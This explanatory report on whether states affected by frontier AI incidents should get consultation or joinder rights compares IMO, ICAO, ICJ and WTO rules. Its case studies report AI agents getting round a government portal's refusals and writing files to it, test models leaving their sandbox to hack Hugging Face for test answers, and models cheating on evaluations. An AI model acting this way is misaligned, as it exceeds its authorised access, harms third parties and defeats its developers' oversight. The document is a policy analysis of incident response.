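# Consultation rights for states affected by frontier AI incidents

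## What a consultation right is, and the incidents that raised the question

A consultation right is the right of one state to ask another for talks on a specific matter. The other state must hold the talks but does not have to give way in them. Treaties on trade, arms control, nuclear safety and the environment contain such rights, and some also provide for a third state with a stake in the matter to join talks that two others have begun. No state has yet used such a right under an AI agreement.

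The question of whether a consultation right should exist became concrete in 2026, when an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government statistics website without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. Australia raised the matter with the company. In the same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Its published terms do not include any other country.

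### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 a research team at OpenAI had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. Its search led to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with aggregate figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that the portal refused the agent's requests several times before the agent found a way round the refusals, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The government has found no sign that the agent reached anyone's personal records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", but ministers were alarmed that nobody had told the agent to do what it did.

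Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June, and documents the government later tabled in parliament support that date. They place the intrusion at around four to five in the morning of 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Some newspapers printed the wrong month, including Hürriyet Daily News, whose *Australia PM criticizes OpenAI over security breach* gives the date as 18 July.

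OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the company found it on 11 August while reviewing old runs for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that a model's developers did not intend. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at its public address for reporting security flaws. The email described the flaw and offered a briefing. Agency staff first saw it the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Officials were still unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to the Associated Press report in WSVN's *OpenAI’s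 breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

The announcement came 98 days after the breach. Nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days, only OpenAI knew for the next 30, and the Australian government had the matter for the last 14. A right to talks between governments could not have shortened the first period and would have done little to shorten the last. It might have helped during the second, but only if the US government had known about the breach.

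Almost all of Australia's next steps concerned OpenAI or Australian agencies. Albanese called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained about the delay and the public mailbox. He set up a taskforce under his own department, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI, and sought advice on whether there was an offence for the federal police to investigate. His opening statement to reporters did not mention an approach to the US government, and no press report of one has come to light. This is weak evidence that Australia made none, since governments often raise such matters privately, and Albanese was at the United Nations in New York that week, where he could easily have spoken to US officials. He may also have had reasons not to involve Washington. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the US had already criticised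 Australia over its ban on social media for under-16s and its new rules for technology firms.

The taskforce's brief was similarly domestic. The prime minister's department (PM&C) issued the *Terms of Reference* on the day of the announcement. They called for recommendations on what AI firms should report, how Australian agencies should share information, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. Relations with other states appear only in a background mention of Australia's work towards common international standards for incident reporting. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government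 website* presents the outcome more strongly, as a firm decision to make companies report at once when their models go rogue. Either way, the duty would fall on companies and would give Australia no claim on the government of a company's home country.

Such a claim might have been useful even though OpenAI cooperated once it had written. The company shared the flaw that the agent had found, offered evidence and gave the briefing, and it presumably knew far more about its own model than any American official did. But the US government has legal authority over every AI company on its soil and a view across many incidents, and OpenAI has neither. The wider view mattered within days. Back in Australia at the end of the week, Albanese said there had been dozens of other cases of AI agents getting into information they had no right to see, and that he had not known of them when he announced the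 Medicare breach. Agents had entered sites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and American universities, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Albanese still said that it was for OpenAI to explain why.

A *frontier AI incident* is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorised action. The Medicare breach caused only slight harm, but it qualifies because the action was unauthorised. The *state of origin* is the home state of the system's developer or operator, in this case the United States. In older treaties, it is the home state of some other source of danger. An *affected state* is one that an incident has harmed or may yet harm, as Australia was here.

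### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing to a summit near San Francisco about three years earlier. The two governments then sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated that as a theoretical worry and turned the conversation to US export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The subject then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

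On 20 September 2026, days before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met a Chinese delegation in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents. The Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua reported that Bessent described these as incidents that threaten national security (*США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet containing two commitments, which Berkowitz (2026) summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. One was a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November. The other was a "bilateral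 communication channel for SI incidents" (the *incident channel*).

In the fact sheet, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every sort, though in most writing on the subject the word means a system far more capable than any human. The White House said that China had agreed to use the name too. The name therefore doesn't limit the channel to future systems, and the two governments could use it to send a warning about an agent like the one in the Medicare portal.

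It is unclear whether they want that, because they have not said which incidents call for a warning or what a warning should contain. Specialists who spoke to the broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different views of which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would count under Triolo's view but almost certainly not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought anything involving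 nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

Triolo raised the more basic difficulty that a government can share only what it knows. Both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such a requirement, given the timeline of the Medicare incident, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to send until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

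Other details are equally unclear. Bessent has spoken of warning "promptly" but has not given a deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of mid-November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments have also not announced any arrangement for telling other states what they tell each other.

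In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, which suggests that it was not yet running. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, which is a separate subject from incidents. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government appears to have published an outcome for the round of the dialogue due by November, so the fact sheet and Bessent's remarks remain the best guide to the channel.

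Suppose an American company's agent gets into government systems in both China and Australia on the same day. If the channel works as Bessent described it, Beijing gets a prompt warning. Australia, a US ally, may well hear through its existing security ties, but the channel's known terms don't entitle it to a warning or to a place in any conversation that follows. Australia had by then joined more than 20 countries in a leaders' declaration calling for global AI standards, but the declaration didn't give it a place on the channel either.

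### Four ways for states to deal with an incident

"Notification" and "consultation" require different things of the state of origin, though people use both terms loosely, often for any contact between governments after something has gone wrong.

*Notification* means telling another state that an incident has happened, with no duty to discuss it. OpenAI's email of 10 September was a notification only in the everyday sense, because a company sent it to an agency. As far as the public record shows, no state notified another. Notification between states would have required a message from the US government to the Australian government. That message could have been brief, stating only that an American AI agent had entered the Australian statistics portal on a given date and what flaw it had used.

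*Consultation* means talks that one state may ask another to hold on a specific matter, with neither side able to impose an outcome. If Australia had held such a right against the United States, Albanese could have asked American officials questions that Altman was in no position to answer, such as whether US law requires a company to report an intrusion abroad, whether other companies' agents had done the same thing, and whether the government would restrict the testing of unreleased models on the open internet. The Americans would have had to discuss these questions, but could then have declined to change anything. The closest thing to a consultation was the technical briefing of 22 September, which OpenAI gave voluntarily and which dealt with one company's model.

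In a *joint investigation*, the states gather and examine evidence together and try to reach a single account of the facts. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had the records of the agent's run and Services Australia had the server. Each examined its own evidence, with the Signals Directorate helping with the forensic work in Australia, and the briefing brought some of that evidence together. In a joint investigation, American officials with the authority to demand records from OpenAI would have worked alongside the Australians from the start. They would have produced findings about what happened, and the question of whether anyone had broken the law would have been handled separately.

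That is the role of *adjudication*, in which a court, tribunal or panel makes a binding decision on whether a party has broken a legal duty. Between Australia and the United States, adjudication would require a duty that the US owed to Australia, such as a duty to supervise its AI companies, and a court whose authority over the dispute both countries had accepted. Albanese sought advice about possible offences, which could lead to a different kind of case, an Australian prosecution of a private company. Even a conviction would not have obliged the US government to act.

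These categories overlap in practice, since a warning can prompt questions and a consultation can end in a decision to investigate together, but they are clear enough to classify the new US–China arrangement. Based on what the two governments have said, the incident channel is for notification. The dialogue consists of scheduled meetings on AI in general, and there is no public sign that either country can call a meeting about a particular incident and expect the other to attend. So even China and the United States do not appear to have given each other a consultation right over frontier AI incidents. A country that wants to join their talks is asking to join an arrangement that is not yet settled.

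### Joinder, and how to compare the clauses

*Joinder* is the admission of a third state to a consultation that others have begun. The states that hold the original consultation are the *consulting states*, and any other state is a *third state*. The best-known model comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may ask to join a consultation in which they have a substantial trade interest.

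Joinder lets an affected state enter talks between other states instead of opening its own. Suppose Australia and the United States had consulted about the Medicare breach, and New Zealand had discovered traces of the same agent on one of its health sites. With a consultation right of its own, New Zealand could have opened separate talks with Washington, but they would have come late, perhaps after the first two governments had settled on an account of the facts and a way for American companies to report intrusions. With joinder, it would have heard the explanations when Australia did and could have spoken before the other two reached an understanding. Joinder gives the original pair less privacy, however, and each additional government makes sensitive information harder to protect. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US–China channel would depend on how it protects such information.

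No one has yet formally used the consultation clause of an AI agreement, a step called *invocation*, so evidence on how joinder works has to come from older treaties about other dangers and disputes. Those treaties differ a great deal in wording, but they can be compared on five questions.

1. Who may ask? A treaty can open its consultations to all its parties, to a named few, or only to states that pass some test. The incident channel has two members, and neither has announced any way for a third state to approach it.

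2. On what interest? A *substantial interest* is the stake that a third state must show before it may join, and its content varies from treaty to treaty. Australia would have passed almost any test once it knew about the breach. But it did not detect the intrusion itself, and for 84 days it had no idea that it had an interest to assert. A test that demands proof of harm may shut out a state whose only evidence sits on a developer's computers abroad.

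3. Who decides whether the interest is good enough? It may be the third state itself, the consulting states together, an international body, or one of the consulting states alone. In disputes about a state's conduct the *complainant* is the state that requests the consultation and the *respondent* is the state that receives the request. If the respondent alone decides, the third state's "right" to join is closer to a right to ask politely.

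4. What does the joined state receive? The range runs from a seat and a chance to speak, through copies of the documents, to a say in any settlement. With AI incidents the documents are the awkward part. Services Australia needed a description of the flaw in its portal in order to close it, whereas another government would mostly need to know how the agent had behaved, and a full technical account in many hands could help someone repeat the intrusion elsewhere.

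5. What happens if the request fails? The third state may get nothing at all, or a statement of reasons, or the option of starting a consultation of its own, or a route to some higher body. Had OpenAI refused to brief anyone in September, Australia could still have fallen back on its own police, courts and parliament. A state that two foreign governments turn away from their talks has no comparable fallback unless a treaty supplies one.

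## Which states count as affected

Treaties use other tests besides the WTO's "substantial trade interest". The main treaty on nuclear accidents protects states that are or may be "physically affected". Shipping and aviation law rely on lists of facts, such as where an accident happened and whose citizens died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, requires a legal interest, which is much harder to show. The drafters of these rules were not thinking of AI, so the best way to see which states would qualify under each is to apply it to an AI incident.

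The state affected by the Medicare breach is easy to identify because the agent got into a government's own website. Three weeks later, agents from the same company broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it is much less clear which states that breach affected.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, runs a platform where developers all over the world share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with the standard safeguards removed. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, they were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest released model, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong, reported in the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), is that the models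 inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted the solutions to the test and went to extreme lengths to get them.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset containing hidden code, which the company's software ran. From the first machine, they collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and puts the number of actions at 17,600, most of which failed. The agents reached a database, internal credentials, some source code repositories and five customer datasets that seemed to concern test material, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Four other platforms were victims, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment,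 Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI has said it learned of the matter only from that disclosure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part, and eight days later it said it was working with outside advisers to confirm the effects on other third parties. The two companies investigated together. There is no public sign that any government asked another for talks.

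The United States was both the state of origin and the home state of the victim company, Hugging Face. If no other state counted as affected, the intrusion would be a domestic American matter, with no other state to consult. Whether it was an international incident depends on whether affected states include those that host Hugging Face's servers, those where its users live, or those where people merely run the same OpenAI model.

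### Lists of facts in shipping and aviation

The broadest list is in IMO's *Casualty Investigation Code* (2008), which contains the International Maritime Organization's rules for investigating accidents at sea. The Code took effect on 1 January 2010 and is mandatory under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. A "substantially interested State" is one that meets any of seven descriptions:

1. It is "the flag State of a ship involved in a marine casualty or marine incident".
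2. It is "the coastal State involved in a marine casualty or marine incident".
3. It is a state "whose environment was severely or significantly damaged by a marine casualty", including the environment of its recognised waters and territories.
4. The consequences of a casualty or incident "caused, or threatened, serious harm to that State", or to offshore structures under its jurisdiction.
5. As a result of a marine casualty, "nationals of that State lost their lives or received serious injuries".
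6. It has "important information at its disposal" that the investigating states "consider useful to the investigation".
7. It "for some other reason establishes an interest that is considered significant" by the investigating states.

The flag state is the state where the ship is registered. A marine casualty involves actual harm, such as a death, the loss of a ship or severe pollution, whereas a marine incident is a near miss. Whether a state fits most of the descriptions is a question of fact, though "significantly" and "serious" leave room for argument. A state that claims to qualify because it has useful information, or for "some other reason", has to persuade the investigators.

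The term "substantially interested State" has been tied to consultation for decades. The aims of the Code's 1997 predecessor included, in IMO's words, a framework for "consultation and co-operation between substantially interested States". An interested state may take part in the investigation as far as practicable and comment on the draft report. According to the British government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, it has no formal way to make recommendations to the investigating state, but the investigators must consider its comments and respond to them. The IMO is now revising the Code, and a sub-committee had a full draft before it in July 2026, according to The Nautical Institute's *The IMO’s sub-Committee on the Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026).

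When two ships collide, both flag states have a substantial interest, whichever ship was at fault. By analogy, the home state of the company whose agents attacked and the home state of the company they attacked would both qualify. In the July 2026 incident, both were the United States. The country where the servers are located corresponds to the coastal state. Hugging Face didn't give the clusters' location in its disclosure, but it lets some paying customers keep their data in Europe, so a European country could have been in this position. A user's home state has a weaker claim because the harm to the state must be serious, and harm involving five datasets about AI tests hardly meets that standard.

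The analogy with ships fails for location, because a ship is in one place at a time. The agents in July worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and kept moving their control points on public services. Several countries may have hosted part of the attack without their governments noticing, and each could claim to be the equivalent of a coastal state.

Aviation law uses a narrower test and divides rights more sharply. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets the rules for investigations in its *Annex 13* (2024). The state where the accident happened normally runs the investigation. The states of the aircraft's registration, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and join the discussions of causes.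 These states also receive the draft report for comment. Any other state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request may also send a representative, but the investigators can limit that representative to the matter on which the state helped.

A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries has far fewer rights. Under paragraph 5.27 it has a "special interest" and may appoint an expert. The expert may visit the scene, receive progress updates and the facts that investigators have approved for public release, and obtain a copy of the final report. The expert has no right to examine the evidence or comment on the draft, although the investigating state may allow both. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) explains that such a state doesn't normally have information that would help the investigators. The expert is there mainly so that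 those directly affected can learn what happened. According to an ICAO training slide, the expert need not be an investigator and in the past was probably a pathologist.

This right can be of little use, as Canada found after Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020. All 176 people on board died, including 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. Iran ran the investigation because the plane came down on its territory. Ukraine could take part fully as the state of registration, but Canada had only the right to appoint an expert. Canada's Transportation Safety Board sent investigators to Tehran, where they saw the site and the wreckage. Iran later invited the board to attend the reading of the flight recorders in Paris, which paragraph 5.27 did not require. When Iran published its final report in March 2021, the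 board's chair, Kathy Fox, objected that it did not explain why the missiles had been launched. The citizenship test was also complicated to apply, because many of the dead were also Iranian citizens and Iran does not recognise dual nationality.

Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A state of origin would face a milder conflict of interest if it had to explain how it had supervised its own AI companies. In March 2026 ICAO approved guidance for investigations with a conflict of interest, under which the investigating state may, but need not, invite third-party states to observe. The amendment applies from November 2028.

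Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face intrusion, so no state would have a special interest under paragraph 5.27, even if every customer's data had been stolen. A test of bodily harm suits air crashes, but it misses most of what AI agents have done so far. The rule that the place of the accident decides who investigates also fits AI badly, because wreckage lies where the plane came down, while the developer keeps the records of an agent's run, usually in the state of origin. Having two grades of access is easier to apply to AI, because a state whose citizens were harmed could learn the facts without seeing the technical details of an attack.

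### The legal interest that the ICJ requires

Article 62 of the ICJ's Statute lets a state apply to intervene in a case between other states. The applicant must have "an interest of a legal nature which may be affected by the decision", and the Court decides whether it does. By the end of 2011, states had made 15 applications. Seven, all in disputes over French nuclear tests, lapsed without a ruling when the Court ended the main proceedings. The Court ruled on the other eight and granted three: Nicaragua's in 1990, Equatorial Guinea's in 1999 and Greece's in 2011. More have followed, including one by Guatemala in 2023 in a dispute between Belize and Honduras, and several in South Africa's genocide case against Israel.

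Greece succeeded because the case bore directly on its own courts' decisions. Greek courts had ordered Germany to pay for a wartime massacre, Italian courts had allowed the claimants to enforce that order in Italy, and the ICJ had to decide whether Italy could do so. Costa Rica failed in the same year, in a maritime dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia. It pointed to waters it claimed, but the Court said it could stop the boundary line before reaching them, so the decision would not affect Costa Rica's rights. Malta had failed in 1981 because it was worried about the principles the Court would lay down in a case between Tunisia and Libya, a concern that any other state in the region could have raised.

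Suppose a country that hosted some of Hugging Face's servers sued the United States at the ICJ for failing to supervise OpenAI. A second host country might be able to intervene if the ruling would in effect settle its own claim. The users' home states would probably not be allowed to intervene, since an ICJ judgment binds only the parties and would leave their own claims intact. States where people run the same model would be in Malta's position, with an interest in the general rule but not in the particular dispute.

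A court has good reason to be this strict, because its judgment is final and the parties have agreed to let it decide their dispute. A consultation does not end in a judgment, so the same test would only exclude states that had suffered real harm but had no legal claim that a decision could affect.

### An escalation test made for AI

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, started from AI incidents instead of adapting an older treaty. They wanted criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight of them in order:

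1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Scope: does an existing rule exclude it, as many rules exclude military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate before anyone has confirmed harm.
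4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should treat them as one?
5. Harm: is it of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Cross-border propagation: does containing the incident require international coordination? The assessor looks at how and how fast it spreads, how many jurisdictions it has reached, and whether any of them lacks the information or capacity to respond.
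7. Irreversible cross-border harm: does permanent damage in one jurisdiction have effects in others? Here the assessor checks in turn whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state.
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means states need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

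Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and structured variants of them. Five incidents met the criteria for "escalate": a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation. Two met the criteria for "alert". In one, researchers found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens on a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The remaining three fell under "discard": an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the use of AI for military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried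 out a school shooting.

The exercise shows that people can apply the criteria to real events. It is weaker evidence that governments in a dispute would reach the same results, because the assessors were testing their own framework and acknowledge that others might judge the cases differently.

The paper assesses regulation as it stood in April 2026 and does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion best fits the criterion of loss of developer control, which points to escalation. OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company for five days, and OpenAI heard about it from the victim. A government that wanted to play down the incident could argue that OpenAI never lost control in the sense intended, since the models were still pursuing the test they had been given. The intrusion would then probably be an alert, like the exposed agent database, because the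 harm was moderate but other systems share the weakness.

### Five groups of states compared

Gomez and colleagues' criteria classify incidents but not states. Applying a consultation right requires classifying both, so the last column of the table gives the criterion under which each group's position would matter. The other columns are based on the analogies above, and the ICJ column assumes the lawsuit is against the United States.

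| Group of states | IMO Code | ICAO Annex 13 | ICJ Article 62 | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of origin (United States) | Yes, as a flag state | Full participation, as home of designer and operator | Already a party | Loss of developer control: escalate |
| Victim company's home state (also the United States) | Yes, as flag state of the struck ship | No separate right | Already a party | Harm, but below "severe" |
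| States hosting the servers | Yes, as coastal states | Run the investigation | Possible, if the ruling would settle their own claim | Cross-border, if containment needs their help |
| States of users | Only with serious harm or the investigators' agreement | No, as nobody died or was injured | Unlikely | Cross-border, if stolen data or credentials spread |
| States running the same model | Only with useful information or the investigators' agreement | Only if they help on request | No | Near miss, if they share the weakness: alert |

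The users' states have a stronger claim under data protection law than under most of these tests. HSF Kramer point out that British and EU rules on personal data breaches apply even when no human carried out the attack. But on 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer or partner data. A user's government could not have proved harm that day, and by the time it could, the first talks might have been over. The words "or threatened" in the IMO Code would help that government if the threatened harm was serious enough.

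States where the same model is merely in use have the most disputed claim. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol is on the European market and that OpenAI has duties there under the EU's AI Act. European regulators have an obvious reason to ask whether the model might do the same thing again. But OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and a second, unreleased model took part, so the version Europeans use might never behave this way.

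The European Commission acted before there was a settled theory of which states have an interest in an incident. By 31 July it had received briefings from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that by October the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, though lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered them. According to Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official considered effects on the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates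 AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The EU could act because OpenAI sells to a very large market there. A small country whose citizens use the same model would have the same worry but far less power to get answers from the company. That is a reason to give such countries some access to talks between governments. But people use the leading models almost everywhere, so if use of the model were enough for a state to count as affected, nearly every state would qualify after nearly every incident.

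The IMO's "important information" clause offers a narrower basis for taking part. In the same month, according to Al Jazeera, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model it was examining had tried to hack its testing systems and that every frontier model it had tested had attempted to cheat. Britain could have brought those findings to a consultation about Hugging Face. Under the IMO Code or Annex 13, it would have had a fair chance of being included if the investigators wanted its help. Countries without their own testing institute would not benefit from this route.

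### Near misses

The British case was a near miss, because the model did not damage the institute's infrastructure. The institute did not name the developer, so the public cannot tell which country was the state of origin. Under the IMO Code, Britain would have an interest simply because the event happened there. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents short of an accident, and the states of registration, operator, design and manufacture keep their rights in those investigations. But a state whose only claim is that its citizens were killed or injured has no rights until someone has been hurt.

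If Hugging Face had caught the agents on the first machine, its users' governments could have relied only on the IMO's "threatened" harm, and they would have had to show that the threat was to the state. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the event could still have produced an alert, because the same kind of agent might get past another company's defences. That seems the better result for AI, because other governments can close the weakness before it causes much harm, and an alert only requires states to share information.

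Existing reporting law would often fail to bring a near miss to anyone's attention. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, both require actual harm in most cases before a company must report. They also found that developers can usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it. A treaty that counts near misses as a ground for joinder would therefore do little for a third state unless someone else had a duty to tell that state about them.

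### Harm spread over many states

When harm is spread thinly across many states, some treaties entitle all of them to take part and others may entitle none, depending on what the treaty counts. Under Annex 13 a single death is enough, so an accident that killed a hundred people from fifty countries would entitle all fifty to send an expert. A single death is also enough under the IMO Code, but its threshold for other damage applies to each state separately. If an AI agent stole the savings of a thousand people in each of a hundred countries, there would be a hundred thousand victims, but perhaps no state could show serious harm to itself.

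Gomez and colleagues deal with this by adding cases together before they judge severity. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3, but together the images counted as severe. However, when the assessors used scales with quantified descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category. Both scored level 3 in several, but the framework had no way to combine categories, so the decision to escalate still rested on the assessors' view that the total was severe.

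Financial regulators rely more on numerical thresholds. Under the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms, the criteria for a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients and effects in two or more member states. Such thresholds are easy to apply, but a rule that required only two affected countries would cover almost any fault in a popular AI product.

Some harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If these people are distributed in the same way as users overall, a country with 1% of the users has about 5,000 of them in any week. Harm of this kind is continuous and worldwide, so Gomez and colleagues found that it would satisfy their cross-border criterion permanently. Escalating every time the criterion is met would make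 escalation meaningless, but never escalating would leave one of the largest harms overlooked. A joinder clause with the same criterion would have a similar problem, since every state could ask at any time to join any talks about a widely used chatbot.

Harm can also come from several systems at once. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft reporting guidance for assuming that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. Its example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another until prices rose, without any agreement between the sellers. If developers in three countries had built those algorithms, there would be three states of origin and no single incident to consult about.

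For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change. Companies and governments would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set a tolerance for each, much as banks do with fraud losses. A sudden rise above the normal level would count as the incident. They propose this for escalation, but it could also help identify affected states, since a country where the rate had doubled would have a stronger claim to be consulted than one where it had not changed. However, developers hold most of the usage data, so a third state would need figures from a foreign company or its home government to show that it should be consulted.

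## How a third state joins trade consultations at the WTO

The most developed joinder clause is Article 4.11 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), which has applied to trade disputes between members since 1995. It lets a member with a "substantial trade interest" ask to join consultations between two others. Either of those two can keep it out, the complainant through the legal basis it chooses for its consultation request and the respondent by refusing the third member's request to join.

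### From the request to the first meeting

A dispute begins when one member asks another for consultations about a measure, such as a tariff, an import ban or a subsidy. The complainant must put the request in writing, identify the measure and give the legal basis for the complaint. It must also notify the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), the committee of all WTO members that oversees disputes. The WTO then circulates the request to all members before the talks begin.

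A third state that wants to join must tell the consulting states and the DSB within ten days after the request for consultations is circulated. It must believe it has a substantial trade interest in the consultations, but the DSU does not define that phrase or set a minimum volume of trade. The respondent then decides whether the claim of interest is "well-founded". If it agrees, the third state joins and the consulting states inform the DSB, which has no role in the decision. The clause on joining gives the respondent no deadline for answering and does not require it to explain a refusal.

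A state whose request to join is refused can request its own consultations. If those fail, it can ask for a panel, normally three experts who rule on whether the measure breaks WTO law. This is a substantial fallback for a state with a grievance against the respondent, but it is of little use to a state that benefits from the measure and wanted to join to defend it, because it has no complaint to bring.

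The DSU has an ordinary timetable and a faster one for urgent cases, including disputes over perishable goods. The periods below run from the day the respondent receives the request, except the third state's, which runs from the day the request is circulated.

| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent replies | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Third state asks to join | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
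| Consultations begin | Within 30 days | Within 10 days |
| Complainant may request a panel if talks have failed | After 60 days | After 20 days |

The consulting states can agree on a different date for the talks. If the respondent ignores the request, the complainant can go straight to a panel.

The consultations are confidential and do not prejudice a member's rights in later proceedings, so a government can propose a compromise without weakening its legal position. But the consulting states must notify the DSB of any settlement, and any member may raise a point about it there. The settlement must also not impair other members' benefits under WTO agreements. These rules give even a state that did not take part some protection against a deal at its expense.

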